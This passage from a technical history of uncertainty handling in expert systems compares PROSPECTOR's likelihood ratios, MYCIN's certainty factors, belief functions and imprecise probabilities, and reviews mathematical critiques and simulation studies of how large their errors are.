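In the same year as Shortliffe's memo, a group at SRI International published a scheme similar in several ways to the one the Stanford team had shelved. In *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) start from the same difficulty as MYCIN's builders, that a program without adequate statistical samples has to rely on experts' subjective judgment. Most systems of the time therefore used informal methods, but Duda, Hart and Nilsson kept Bayes' theorem and asked the experts for its inputs.

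Each rule in PROSPECTOR carries two likelihood ratios. Logical sufficiency, or LS, is the ordinary likelihood ratio of the evidence, and the program multiplies the odds by it when the evidence is present. When the evidence is absent, the program multiplies them by logical necessity, or LN, instead:

LN = p(not e | h) / p(not e | not h)

Suppose a geologist gives an ore deposit a prior of 0.01 at a typical site, and judges that altered rock has an LS of 20 and an LN of 0.5. Finding altered rock raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 0.17. Establishing that there is no altered rock lowers the probability to 0.005. With two numbers, the geologist can give the presence of a sign much more weight than its absence. A MYCIN rule has a single factor and applies only when its premise holds, so an expert who wants the absence of a sign to count must write another rule.

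The scheme also needs a prior for every proposition, including intermediate ones such as "the rock is altered", and the experts' numbers can be inconsistent. The prior of 0.01 for a deposit and the two ratios imply that about 3 per cent of sites have altered rock, but a geologist asked separately might say 10 per cent. This would do no harm if evidence were always certain, but a field observer may be only fairly sure of what the rock shows. The standard formula then averages the probabilities of a deposit with and without altered rock, 0.17 and 0.005, weighted by how likely altered rock is. If the observer has learned nothing and the geologist's 10 per cent still stands, the average is 0.021, about double the original prior, even though there is no new evidence.

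PROSPECTOR avoids this by fixing three points. The probability of a deposit stays at 0.01 when the probability of altered rock equals the geologist's prior, rises to 0.17 when altered rock is certainly present, and falls to 0.005 when it is certainly absent. The program draws straight lines between these points. An observation that raises the probability of altered rock from the prior of 10 per cent to 55 per cent, halfway to certainty, raises the probability of a deposit to 0.089. The program converts this back into a likelihood ratio, about 9.7, and multiplies it with the ratios from other rules as if the pieces of evidence were conditionally independent. For premises joined by "and" or "or" it uses the minimum and the maximum, like MYCIN. PROSPECTOR therefore supplements its basic Bayesian formula with several improvised methods, which let it accept inconsistent numbers from experts.

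Geologists described each type of ore deposit in a model, which *PROSPECTOR* (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, 1978) represents as a network of inference rules. A knowledge base the size of MYCIN's, with about 500 rules, would need at least about 1,000 ratios, plus the priors. Geologists also used the system, answering its questions with a number from −5 (certainly absent) to 5 (certainly present). Unlike MYCIN's physicians, they could volunteer information before the program asked for it. A later version for the IBM PC, muPROSPECTOR, accepted only yes or no answers.

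PROSPECTOR's record in the field rests largely on one success. Textbooks credit it with an important part in finding a molybdenum deposit, which they value at 100 million dollars. This shows that the program could give useful advice about a real site, but its success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many other sites it rated highly and what drilling found there. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists the MYCIN studies and John Gaschnig's 1979 studies of PROSPECTOR as the principal formal evaluations of an expert system's decisions up to that time. Both groups undertook them largely because potential users were sceptical.

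Comparing the two projects weakens the common explanation that builders avoided probability because they lacked data. Both projects lacked data and relied on experts, yet SRI's group obtained two ratios per rule and a set of priors from geologists, while some of the Stanford group thought even two numbers per rule too much to ask of physicians. A lack of data rules out probabilities based on counted cases, but it is no reason to prefer a certainty factor to a probability when both come from an expert's judgment. The projects may have differed because of their fields, their experts or their engineers' preferences, and the builders' reports are not enough to separate these explanations.

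### How tools spread certainty factors

MYCIN had its greatest influence through EMYCIN, which van Melle developed by keeping MYCIN's inference engine and removing its rules about infections. A builder in another field supplies new rules, and the engine handles the questions, chaining, explanations and certainty factors. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, EMYCIN's designers shifted their attention from a system's users to its builders, and aimed to cut the time needed to create a system. *The Emycin Manual*, by van Melle, Scott and colleagues, lists measures of certainty on rules and data among the tool's facilities.

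MYCIN's builders could separate the inference engine from the knowledge because the rules were so plain. Clancey recalls in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the original goal was a simple, uniform formalism that was easy to modify. Certainty factors suit this design because each rule has its own number and the formula is the same for every subject.

EMYCIN showed that MYCIN's engine could be reused. Stanford researchers and others built systems with it for lung function tests, blood clotting disorders, electronics, tax advice and structural engineering. EMYCIN is weaker evidence for certainty factors, because SACON, the structural engineering program, performed well with every factor set to 1 and so did not reason with uncertainty. The builders also list problems that did not suit the framework, such as monitoring a patient over time and planning treatment under several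 constraints.

Commercial products followed, including M.1 and Texas Instruments' Personal Consultant. Companies call these products shells because the customer provides the contents. Schocken (2013), in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a reissue of a paper from the 1980s, judged that certainty factors were then the most widely used method in applied expert systems, "primarily due to the popularity" of shells based on them. Bayesian methods were much less common, with PROSPECTOR a notable exception. Schocken gives no count of systems, but the explanation is plausible. A company that already had one of these shells could use certainty factors without any programming, while any other method required it to modify the engine or write a new one.

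For the Stanford group, ease of implementation meant that the formulas fit into a few lines of code. Gordon Novak's TMYCIN, or "Tiny EMYCIN", shows how little was needed. *TMYCIN Expert System Tool* describes it as a small package, written from scratch, that provides some of EMYCIN's most commonly used features. For the buyer of a shell, ease depended instead on what somebody else had already programmed, so a sounder method with equally short formulas would have been at a disadvantage simply because it arrived later.

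The popularity of certainty factors in the 1980s is poor evidence of how well they work, since many builders adopted them as part of the expert-system shell they used. Schocken points out that some of these systems performed impressively even though the formulas agree with probability theory only under narrow conditions that real problems seldom meet. He suspects that experienced knowledge engineers compensated without saying so, by adding intermediate hypotheses and dividing the problem until the remaining pieces of evidence were nearly independent. MYCIN's builders describe similar repairs. If this is right, the systems performed well partly because of their engineers' skill, and a less experienced builder using the same shell could expect worse results.

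## What mathematical analysis shows about soundness

The MYCIN team presented certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. The first published analysis found that they were largely probability theory with an unstated assumption of independence, and later work identified the assumption exactly. Builders can learn from such results what must be true of a problem for a convenient formula to give the right answer.

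### Adams's critique

MYCIN's inventors defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes:

CF = (p(h | e) − p(h)) / (1 − p(h))

A finding that raises the probability of a disease, p(h), from 0.2 to 0.6 has a factor of 0.5, which is the rise of 0.4 divided by 1 − p(h), or 0.8. If a finding lowers the probability, the definition divides the fall by p(h) instead. The inventors separately proposed the formula x + y(1 − x) as an approximation for combining factors.

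Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, derived the formula for combining factors from ordinary probability. By Bayes' theorem, the definition above equals 1 − p(e | not h)/p(e). Adams assumes that two findings are independent in the whole population, among people with the disease and among people without it. The ratio p(e | not h)/p(e) for both findings together is then the product of their separate ratios. If the findings have factors x and y, the combined factor is therefore 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y(1 − x).

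Independence in the whole population is hard to satisfy, because two symptoms of one disease tend to occur in the same people. It also limits the factors an expert can assign. Suppose 1 person in 11 has the disease. A finding with a factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 8/11, eight times its starting value. A further independent finding can multiply that probability by at most 11/8, since the result can't exceed 1, so its factor can't exceed about 0.04. MYCIN's experts chose factors rule by rule, without considering any such limit.

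Adams also found that certainty factors could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. The minimum rule for "and" fails for hypotheses that exclude each other, because it can give positive support to an impossible combination. Adams thought MYCIN had avoided these problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and expected the model to do worse in many other fields.

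### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Another fault of the original definition is that the final belief depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a reissue of a 1986 paper, demonstrates this with a hypothesis whose initial belief is 0.4. One finding supports it with a factor of 0.7 and another counts against it with a factor of −0.5. Taking the favourable finding first gives 0.82 and then 0.41, while the reverse order gives 0.2 and then 0.76.

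Heckerman therefore gave up the definition and kept the properties that MYCIN's inventors wanted. The order and grouping of findings should not matter, a factor of 0 should change nothing, and equal factors of opposite sign should cancel. Nor should the effect of one finding depend on what else is known. Heckerman proved that any measure of the change from prior to posterior probability with these properties must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio λ. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) contains a closely related proof.

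Many scales meet these conditions. The one that reproduces MYCIN's formula exactly extends the conversion already used for positive factors to negative ones:

CF = (λ − 1)/λ, if λ ≥ 1

CF = λ − 1, if λ < 1

To see why, recall that Bayes' theorem in odds form multiplies likelihood ratios.

- Two supporting findings with factors x and y have ratios 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − y). Converting their product back into a factor gives 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is x + y(1 − x).
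- Two opposing findings have ratios 1 + x and 1 + y. Their product minus 1 is x + y + xy.
- If x is positive and y negative, the product is (1 + y)/(1 − x). Converting it back gives x + y divided by 1 minus the smaller absolute value.

| Likelihood ratios | Product | Factor for the product | MYCIN's formula applied to the separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95 |
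| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.9 |
| 20 and 0.25 | 5 | 0.8 | (0.95 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.8 |

The bottom row uses van Melle's division, a practical repair that gave MYCIN the formula Bayes' theorem requires.

This agreement depends on independence assumptions. Multiplying the ratios is correct in general only if the findings are conditionally independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. The formula for chains needs a similar assumption. In a chain from a to b to c, once we know whether b is true, learning whether a is true must not change the probability of c.

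MYCIN's chain formula also gives a false premise no effect on the conclusion. But if a true premise raises the probability of a conclusion, a false one must lower it, because the original probability is an average of the two cases. Ignoring the false case is nearly right only when the premise was already improbable. In Heckerman's example, extroverts are more likely than others to do social work, and people who like solo backpacking are less likely to be extroverts. When told that someone likes solo backpacking, MYCIN's formula leaves the belief that they do social work unchanged, whereas the corrected formula gives a certainty factor of −0.2.

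The analysis also shows that experts must be asked precisely whether they are giving a final degree of belief or a change in belief. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, another reissue from the 1980s, report that MYCIN's engineers obtained numbers close to p(h | e), the final degree of belief, and then combined them as changes in belief. If an expert says 0.7 and means a final probability, the correct factor for the change in belief is 0.95 for a hypothesis that began at 0.1, but 0.36 for one that began at 0.6. They found the same confusion in INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. It added up "evoking strengths" from 0 to 5, which experts had given as something like final probabilities.

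Heckerman's remedy is to ask the expert how probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, or to have the expert imagine that the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and say what that probability would become given the finding. The first method requires two judgments per rule, which some of MYCIN's team had wanted to avoid.

### Why uncertain rules are not modular

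If we know the rule "if two lines are parallel, then they do not intersect" and we know that two lines are parallel, we can conclude that they don't intersect, no matter how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. MYCIN's builders wanted uncertain rules to work the same way, so that an expert could add one without rereading the other 500.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013, a reissue of a 1986 conference paper) distinguishes two kinds of modularity. Rules are syntactically modular if a programmer can add or delete one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if each rule also remains correct after the change. Logical rules are modular in both senses, but uncertain rules are usually modular only in the syntactic sense. After an edit, the program still runs and doesn't warn the programmer if an old certainty factor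 has become wrong.

In a simple example, urn A holds one white and two black balls, and urn B holds two white and one black. Someone draws two balls from one of the urns without putting the first back. A black second ball proves that the urn is A if the first ball was black, but only favours A if the first was white. A rule that uses a single number for how strongly "the second ball is black" supports urn A can't be right in both situations.

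The example of Mr Holmes's burglar alarm has the same problem in a chain of rules. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, turns on the radio and hears a report of one. Heckerman adds two rules to the example: "if newscast, then earthquake", with a factor of 0.9998, and "if earthquake, then alarm", with a factor of 0.95. With the existing rule from alarm to burglary, the newscast supports burglary with a factor of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, even if neither neighbour has called. If both have called, the newscast raises the factor for burglary from 0.94 to 0.99.

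Holmes should reach the opposite conclusion, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if there is a burglary, 0.2 if there is only an earthquake and 0.01 if there is neither. The two calls have a combined likelihood ratio of 20 for the alarm. Without an earthquake, they multiply the odds of a burglary by

(0.95 × 20 + 0.05) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) = 16

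If Holmes is sure that there was an earthquake, the multiplier is

(0.95 × 20 + 0.05) / (0.2 × 20 + 0.8) = 4

The rule fails because it ignores where the belief in the alarm came from. The calls are effects of the alarm, so they may increase belief in its causes. The earthquake is itself a cause of the alarm, and belief in one cause should not increase belief in another through the alarm.

Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary, with a factor of −0.7, doesn't fix the system. If nobody had called, the newscast should leave Holmes's belief in a burglary unchanged, but the new rule would lower it. A correct system needs a rule for each combination of the two calls and the newscast, eight in all, and each further observation doubles the number. A belief network avoids this because the expert describes only how burglary and earthquake jointly affect the alarm, and the program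 computes the indirect effects.

MYCIN's formula also gives too much weight to evidence from a shared source. In Henrion's example, which Heckerman retells, radio, television and newspaper reports all state that thousands of people have died after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, but all the reports rest on a single telephone interview. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, the formula combines them into 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94. That would be right for three independent investigations, but for three reports of one interview the combined factor should be no more than 0.6. When findings tend not to occur together, the formula gives their combination too little weight.

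To repair this, an engineer must know where the evidence came from. An engineer who knows about the interview can make it an intermediate step, so that the reports support "the interview took place", which in turn supports "thousands died". In the burglary example, the alarm is the intermediate step between the neighbours' calls and the burglary. Heckerman grants that certainty factors handle those calls better than simple Bayes would if applied directly to burglary.

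### Three or more hypotheses

For one hypothesis and its negation, certainty factors require the same independence assumptions as simple Bayes. With three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses, they require much stronger assumptions, because the negation of one hypothesis is a mixture of all the others.

Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate this with three equally likely urns. One contains only white balls, one only black balls, and one equal numbers of both. Each ball goes back after it is drawn, so draws from a given urn are independent. The probability that the first ball is black is 1/2 if the urn is mixed and also 1/2 if it is not, so drawing a black ball first doesn't change the probability that the urn is mixed. But after a white ball has ruled out the all-black urn, a black ball proves that the urn is mixed. The same finding therefore has a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and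 1 in the second.

With three or more hypotheses, such a system can use little evidence without contradicting itself. In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed that the two independence assumptions together prevent any evidence from changing any probability. Clark Glymour found a counterexample, but Johnson (1985) then proved in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* that for each hypothesis at most one finding can have any effect.

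The proof takes n exclusive hypotheses that cover all the possibilities, and two findings, E and F. For each hypothesis H, the two independence assumptions together imply

p(E)p(F) − p(E)p(F and H) − p(E and H)p(F) = p(E and F)(1 − p(H)) − p(E and F and H)

Adding these equations over all n hypotheses gives

(n − 2) p(E)p(F) = (n − 2) p(E and F)

With two hypotheses, both sides are zero and nothing follows. With three or more, E and F must be independent overall. Putting that back into the equation for a single hypothesis gives

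(p(E) − p(E | H)) × (p(F) − p(F | H)) = 0

One of the factors must be zero, so at least one of the findings does not change the probability of H. In Johnson's example with four hypotheses, E changes the probabilities of only two of them, and F changes only those of the other two.

Johnson illustrates the difficulty with two instruments that measure the same quantity and have independent errors. If we know the true value, one reading doesn't help predict the other. But if we know only that the true value is not 20, a high reading on one instrument makes a high reading on the other more likely. Johnson concludes that independence given each hypothesis is often a fair approximation, but that also assuming independence given each negation makes a scheme too restrictive to be useful.

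The result applies to PROSPECTOR's likelihood ratios as well as to certainty factors if a builder uses them for several competing hypotheses. Duda, Hart and Nilsson had stated their assumptions only for a single hypothesis and its negation, and in that case the assumptions cause no contradiction. MYCIN, however, contained sets of more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses. Its builders abandoned simple Bayes partly because it assumes independence, but the formula they adopted makes stronger independence assumptions.

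### Belief functions and small chances of error

Belief functions can leave support uncommitted, so they should be more cautious than certainty factors. Wise and Henrion argue that this caution can become absurd. In the icy-street example, the support for "not icy" is the total probability of the source's states that rule out ice. Only "Fred is careful" rules it out, so the support is that state's probability, 0.8.

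Wise and Henrion then allow a remote chance that Fred was careful but the streets are icy anyway, perhaps because he misheard the question or the temperature has since fallen. Now neither of Fred's states rules out ice. The support for "not icy" drops from 0.8 to 0, and all the belief goes to the set "icy or not icy", which expresses total ignorance. The drop is just as large for a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ as for one of 0.1. In their probability model, a chance of 0.001 lowers the minimum probability of "not icy" only from 0.8 to 0.799. Wise and Henrion point out that every military sensor is fallible, so anyone who applied the definition strictly would have to ignore reports of incoming missiles.

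Shafer's reason for the theory is that the Bayesian answer needs numbers that may not exist. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, give the formula for a version of the same example. If r is the prior probability of what Fred reports and s is the chance that Fred is right when careless, the posterior probability is

(0.8r + 0.2rs) / (0.8r + 0.2rs + 0.2(1 − r)(1 − s))

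The answer is 0.9 when r and s are both 0.5, but falls to 0.5 if r is 0.1. Someone who knows neither number has no basis for choosing between these answers, so Shafer's refusal to choose is reasonable. But the calculation also shows that 0.8 is not a safe minimum for a Bayesian, whose answer may be well below that if ice was very likely beforehand.

A user of belief functions can avoid the collapse by describing the source in more detail, assigning 0.799 to "Fred is careful and right" and 0.201 to everything else. The support for "not icy" is then 0.799. Wise and Henrion object that this kind of repair requires judging how Fred's reliability relates to the state of the streets, which Shafer had hoped to avoid. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Shafer (1987) accepts that even belief functions need more structure than a set of separate rules, and maintains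 that any argument from probability "requires design as well as numerical inputs". The discontinuity is therefore a serious objection to applying the definition mechanically, but a weaker one to a model whose designer has considered how the source can fail.

In Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, John Lemmer expects belief functions to be harder to elicit than probabilities, because they require many more numbers, whose meaning is less intuitive.

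### Must a measure of belief be a probability?

Some defenders of probability wanted a general proof that would make it unnecessary to criticise the alternatives one at a time. The physicist Richard Cox had published an argument of this kind in 1946, and Horvitz and colleagues restated it for builders of expert systems as seven properties that a measure of belief should have:

- **Clarity.** Each proposition is precise enough for an all-knowing observer to tell whether it is true.
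- **Scalar continuity.** A single real number expresses a degree of belief, and it can vary continuously between certain falsehood and certain truth.
- **Completeness.** Every well-defined proposition can have a degree of belief.
- **Context dependency.** Belief in one proposition may depend on belief in others.
- **Hypothetical conditioning.** Belief in "A and B" is a function of belief in A and belief in B supposing that A is true.
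- **Complementarity.** Belief in "not A" falls as belief in A rises.
- **Consistency.** Logically equivalent propositions receive equal belief.

According to Cox's theorem, any measure with these properties is a probability or a rescaled version of one. Anyone who prefers a different method must therefore reject at least one of the properties. Fuzzy set methods that allow vague propositions violate the clarity property, and belief functions violate completeness. Fuzzy methods that calculate belief in "A and B" as the minimum of the beliefs in A and B violate hypothetical conditioning, because they use only the two separate beliefs. Horvitz and colleagues found the original certainty factor model inconsistent, because the order of evidence matters under its definition but doesn't affect the result of its combining formula.

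Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011, first published in 1999) identifies a gap in Cox's theorem involving the function F, which gives the degree of belief in "A and B". In probability theory F is multiplication, so the way three numbers are grouped doesn't affect the result. Cox's proof needs grouping to make no difference for all numbers between 0 and 1. The listed properties guarantee this only for numbers that occur as degrees of belief in the problem, and a finite problem has finitely many of those.

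Halpern exploits the gap by constructing a measure on just 12 possibilities that no rescaling turns into a probability. Multiplying 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives 3/19 however they are grouped. Halpern's function F, though smooth and increasing, gives 3/19 with one grouping and slightly less with the other. Most problems in artificial intelligence are finite, so the gap affects the cases that matter to builders.

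The counterexample shows only that the properties don't imply the conclusion on their own. Builders would gain nothing by using Halpern's measure, because it can be made as close as one likes to a true probability. Additional assumptions can restore the theorem, such as the assumption that any finite problem could be extended with an unlimited supply of irrelevant events like coin tosses. However, Halpern's follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, calls the known assumptions strong and arguably not natural. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) proves a similar result for finite problems from different premises, which require the extended logic to keep certain properties of ordinary logic.

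Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian statistician, argued from scoring rules. A scoring rule penalises a forecaster according to what turns out to be true. One such rule sets a penalty of (1 − x)² for assigning x to a true statement and x² for assigning x to a false one. Suppose someone assigns 0.6 to "rain" and 0.6 to "no rain". The total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Assigning 0.5 to each would reduce the total to 0.5, so the inconsistent forecaster does worse in either case.

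Bruno de Finetti had proved the general result for this rule, and Lindley extended it in 1982 to a broad class of rules. Lindley's version shows that sensible forecasts obey the laws of probability after a transformation, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) notes that this transformation makes the theorem harder to interpret. Later proofs don't use the transformation. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) finds the weakest continuity condition under which, for every inconsistent forecast, some consistent forecast scores better whatever happens.

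The scoring argument proves that a better consistent forecast exists, but a builder still has to find it. It therefore supports less than Lindley (1987) claimed in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, which challenged supporters of other methods to find anything that probability could not do better. Someone who knows nothing can be consistent by giving 0.5 to every statement and its negation. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to a true statement and 0.2 to its negation is inconsistent, yet receives a penalty of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the consistent forecaster. If a convenient method lets experts put more knowledge into a system, it may give better answers than a sound method with poor numbers.

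### Walley's case for upper and lower probabilities

Cox and Lindley both assume that one number is enough to express a degree of belief. The statistician Peter Walley calls this the "dogma of precision". If someone shows you an urn of coloured balls and tells you nothing about the colours, no single number is obviously the right probability that the first ball drawn will be red. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, Walley (1996) proposes using two numbers. The lower probability is the highest rate at which you are prepared to bet on an event, and the upper probability is the rate above which you are prepared to bet against it. At rates between the two, you may have no preference.

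The approach lets an expert give only rough judgments. Suppose a football team can win, draw or lose, and an expert judges that a win is no more likely than not, but at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgments put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2. The maximum entropy principle would assign 1/3 to each result, just as it would if the expert had given no judgments. Walley uses a similar football example to criticize maximum entropy for this.

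Walley judges methods by six criteria. The four theoretical criteria are a clear interpretation, the ability to express imprecision, justified rules of calculation, and consistency. The two practical criteria are that people can supply the assessments and that a computer can carry out the calculations. MYCIN does well on the practical criteria and badly on interpretation, rules and consistency. Bayesian probability does very well on those three and poorly on imprecision and assessment, although Walley accepts that belief networks make both assessment and computation much easier.

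By Walley's standards, upper and lower probabilities make the fewest unjustified assumptions. They also do well on assessment, because the expert can mix numbers with statements such as "A is more probable than B", but they are weaker on computation. Without judgments of independence, the program can find the bounds by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, but this becomes impractical when there are too many assessments. Judgments of independence require a sequence of such calculations, and Walley writes that it was "not yet clear" whether this was feasible for complex problems with many independence judgments, or for belief networks of the kind Bayesians had studied. The bounds may also be too wide to settle a decision, in which case the expert has to supply more judgments or accept that the evidence doesn't decide the matter.

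### What the proofs leave open

Proving that an assumption is false does not show how large the resulting error is. Suppose three diseases are equally likely and a patient has two findings. Each finding occurs with probability 0.8 in disease A, 0.5 in B and 0.1 in C, and the two are independent given each disease. The table compares the correct probabilities with those obtained by multiplying the findings' likelihood ratios for each disease versus its absence, as PROSPECTOR's formula does explicitly and certainty factors do implicitly.

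| Disease | Correct probability | Probability from separate likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second set adds up to 1.17, so it can't be right, but the diseases are in the correct order. A program that treats the most likely disease would still make the same choice, but one that weighs a dangerous treatment for B against the chance that the patient has it might choose differently. In the Chernobyl example, the error grows with every repetition of the story, and in the earthquake example, the conclusion moves in the wrong direction.

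How often real problems in medicine, geology or engineering resemble each of these cases is an empirical question that mathematics cannot settle. Heckerman conceded that MYCIN broke several of the restrictions and still performed as well as experts, and suggested that detailed treatment of uncertainty might not have been critical to its performance. He proposed studying how other systems perform when they violate the restrictions systematically, which researchers could begin to do by simulation.

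## What simulations show about the size of the errors

In a simulation, researchers give every method the same correct inputs, calculate the right answer using probability theory, and measure how far each method's answer is from it. No expert or user takes part, so any error comes from the formulas. Researchers ran the main simulations between about 1985 and 1988.

### Building a standard of comparison

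Because rules specify only part of a joint distribution, Wise and Henrion fill in the rest by maximum entropy, which keeps the distribution as evenly spread as the rules allow. Suppose the only rule is "if A, then B", with a probability of 0.9. The rule doesn't specify the probability of A, or the probability of B when A is false. Maximum entropy sets these to 0.41 and 0.5, respectively.

The researcher then uses minimum cross-entropy to update the distribution with data from a particular case, changing it as little as possible while matching the data. If the data give A a probability of 0.05, the probability of B becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.52. When the data are certain, this gives the same result as Bayes' theorem.

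A system has to apply its rules and the data in separate steps. Wise and Henrion imagine one rule that gives a patient with a swollen belly and morning sickness a 40 per cent chance of pregnancy, and another that gives men no chance. If the patient is a man with both symptoms, no single distribution can satisfy both rules and the data. If the system first builds the distribution from the rules and then updates it with the data, the chance of pregnancy is correctly zero.

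To compare the other methods with this standard, Wise and Henrion translate each method's numbers into probabilities. They read a fuzzy grade directly as a probability. A certainty factor of 1 becomes a probability of 1, a factor of 0 becomes the prior, and a factor of −1 becomes 0, with linear interpolation between these points. They treat belief functions as lower and upper limits on a probability.

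The raw error is the gap between the translated answer and the standard. The largest possible error depends on the true probability. A guess can miss a true probability of 0.5 by at most 0.5, but can miss one near 1 by almost 1. A second score adjusts for this by giving 1 for a perfect answer, 0 for one as good as random guessing and −1 for the worst possible answer.

### The reactor test

Wise and Henrion tried the procedure on the nuclear reactor rules. The nine rules, with strengths from 70 to 95 per cent, link ten observable signs to four kinds of accident through four intermediate propositions. Two further rules set the chance of no accident at 1 per cent, because operators would consult the system only after an alarm, and the chance of exactly one accident at 95 per cent. In each of four cases, the signs pointing to one kind of accident had a probability of 0.95 and all other signs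 had a probability of 0.05. The table shows the average errors on the intermediate propositions in one case. The other three gave similar results.

| Method | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy set method | 0.357 | 0.141 |
| Belief functions | 0.255 | 0.088 |
| MYCIN | 0.237 | 0.065 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| Independence formulas | 0.077 | 0.011 |

Belief functions scored slightly worse than random guessing because they collapsed into total ignorance, as described earlier. The fuzzy method and MYCIN gave answers that were too extreme, especially the fuzzy method.

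The rule from A to B shows how this can happen. When A has a probability of 0.95, the standard and MYCIN's formula both give B 0.88, and the fuzzy method gives 0.86. When A has a probability of 0.05, the standard gives B 0.52, but the fuzzy method multiplies 0.9 by 0.05 and gets 0.045, as if B could not occur without A. MYCIN's formula gives 0.25 if negative factors can pass through the rule. This is closer to the standard than the fuzzy result because the formula starts from B's prior and calculates only a change.

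The independence formulas did well on the intermediate propositions but poorly on the accidents, where their average error was about 0.34. This is probably because they leave a conclusion near 0.5 when its premise is false, whereas the two added rules make most accidents unlikely in any given case. The fuzzy method and MYCIN did better on the accidents than on the intermediate propositions, although one would expect errors to build up along a chain. Wise and Henrion call these results "primarily illustrative" because they come from four cases and one set of rules.

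They also found that strengthening a MYCIN rule can lower belief in its conclusion when the data make the premise less probable than it was initially. Suppose the premise's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a certainty factor of −0.5, and the conclusion has a prior probability of 0.5. A rule with a factor of 0.4 gives the conclusion a factor of −0.2, which lowers its probability to 0.4. A stronger rule, with a factor of 0.8, gives the conclusion a factor of −0.4, which lowers its probability to 0.3.

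The two answers are less absurd than they sound, because ordinary probability also gives them if the conclusion's prior stays at 0.5. With that prior, a premise that strongly supports a conclusion when true must count strongly against it when false. The result is still wrong when an expert strengthens a rule without meaning to change what follows if the premise is false. The problem would seldom have arisen in MYCIN, because the 0.2 threshold described in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* normally stopped a rule with a doubtful premise from running.

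### Errors that cancel

MYCIN's inventors made their own comparison in 1975. According to Henrion, it showed the opposite fault, with MYCIN's factors on average about half as strong as they should have been. In a quarter of the cases, supporting evidence lowered the factor or contrary evidence raised it.

*Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 2013; reissue of a 1986 paper) attributes the weak response to the minimum and maximum formulas, which use one piece of data and discard the rest. Suppose two premises each have a prior of 0.5 and are true together one time in nine. If the evidence gives both a certainty factor of −0.8, "A and B" should get −0.99, but MYCIN gives −0.8, as if only one premise had become doubtful. If the evidence gives one premise 0.8 and the other −0.8, the right answer is −0.50, but MYCIN again gives −0.8 because it ignores the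 favourable evidence.

The error can be far larger when one premise was almost certain from the start, several others were very unlikely, and the evidence proves all the unlikely ones. The combination is now almost certain. But the first premise still has a factor of 0 because nothing about it has changed. The minimum is therefore 0, and MYCIN leaves the combination at its original probability of nearly zero.

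Wise then tested six methods on 36 small sets of one to twelve rules. The sets differed in chain length, the number of premises per rule, the effect of a false premise, and the correlation between premises. Wise ran each set on every combination of input probabilities near 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95. On the scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, a method that assumes conditional independence averaged at least 0.64 on every set. MYCIN's averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.998. Three of the other methods did no better than random guessing on some sets.

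The sixth method was MYCIN with its chain formula corrected, so that a premise that had become less probable could count against the conclusion, but its worst average was 0.01. It did best, at 0.997, on the set where the original MYCIN scored lowest, in which separate rules supported one conclusion. Its four worst sets were among the original's best. When some premises of a rule had become more probable and others less, the corrected version used only the least favourable one and changed the conclusion's probability too much. The original left the probability at its prior value, which was often closer to the truth. MYCIN had two faults that partly cancelled, so correcting only one would have made the program worse.

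### Thousands of small networks

Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas tested PROSPECTOR on very small problems, each with two findings and one conclusion (*Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, 2013, a reissue of another 1986 paper). A complete distribution for such a problem has only eight entries, so a computer can generate as many problems as needed. The group started with 800 random networks and kept 139, dropping those in which, for example, one finding supported the conclusion but both together counted against it. PROSPECTOR's error on networks of the kind they dropped often exceeded 0.5, and they judged that its designers had never meant it to handle them.

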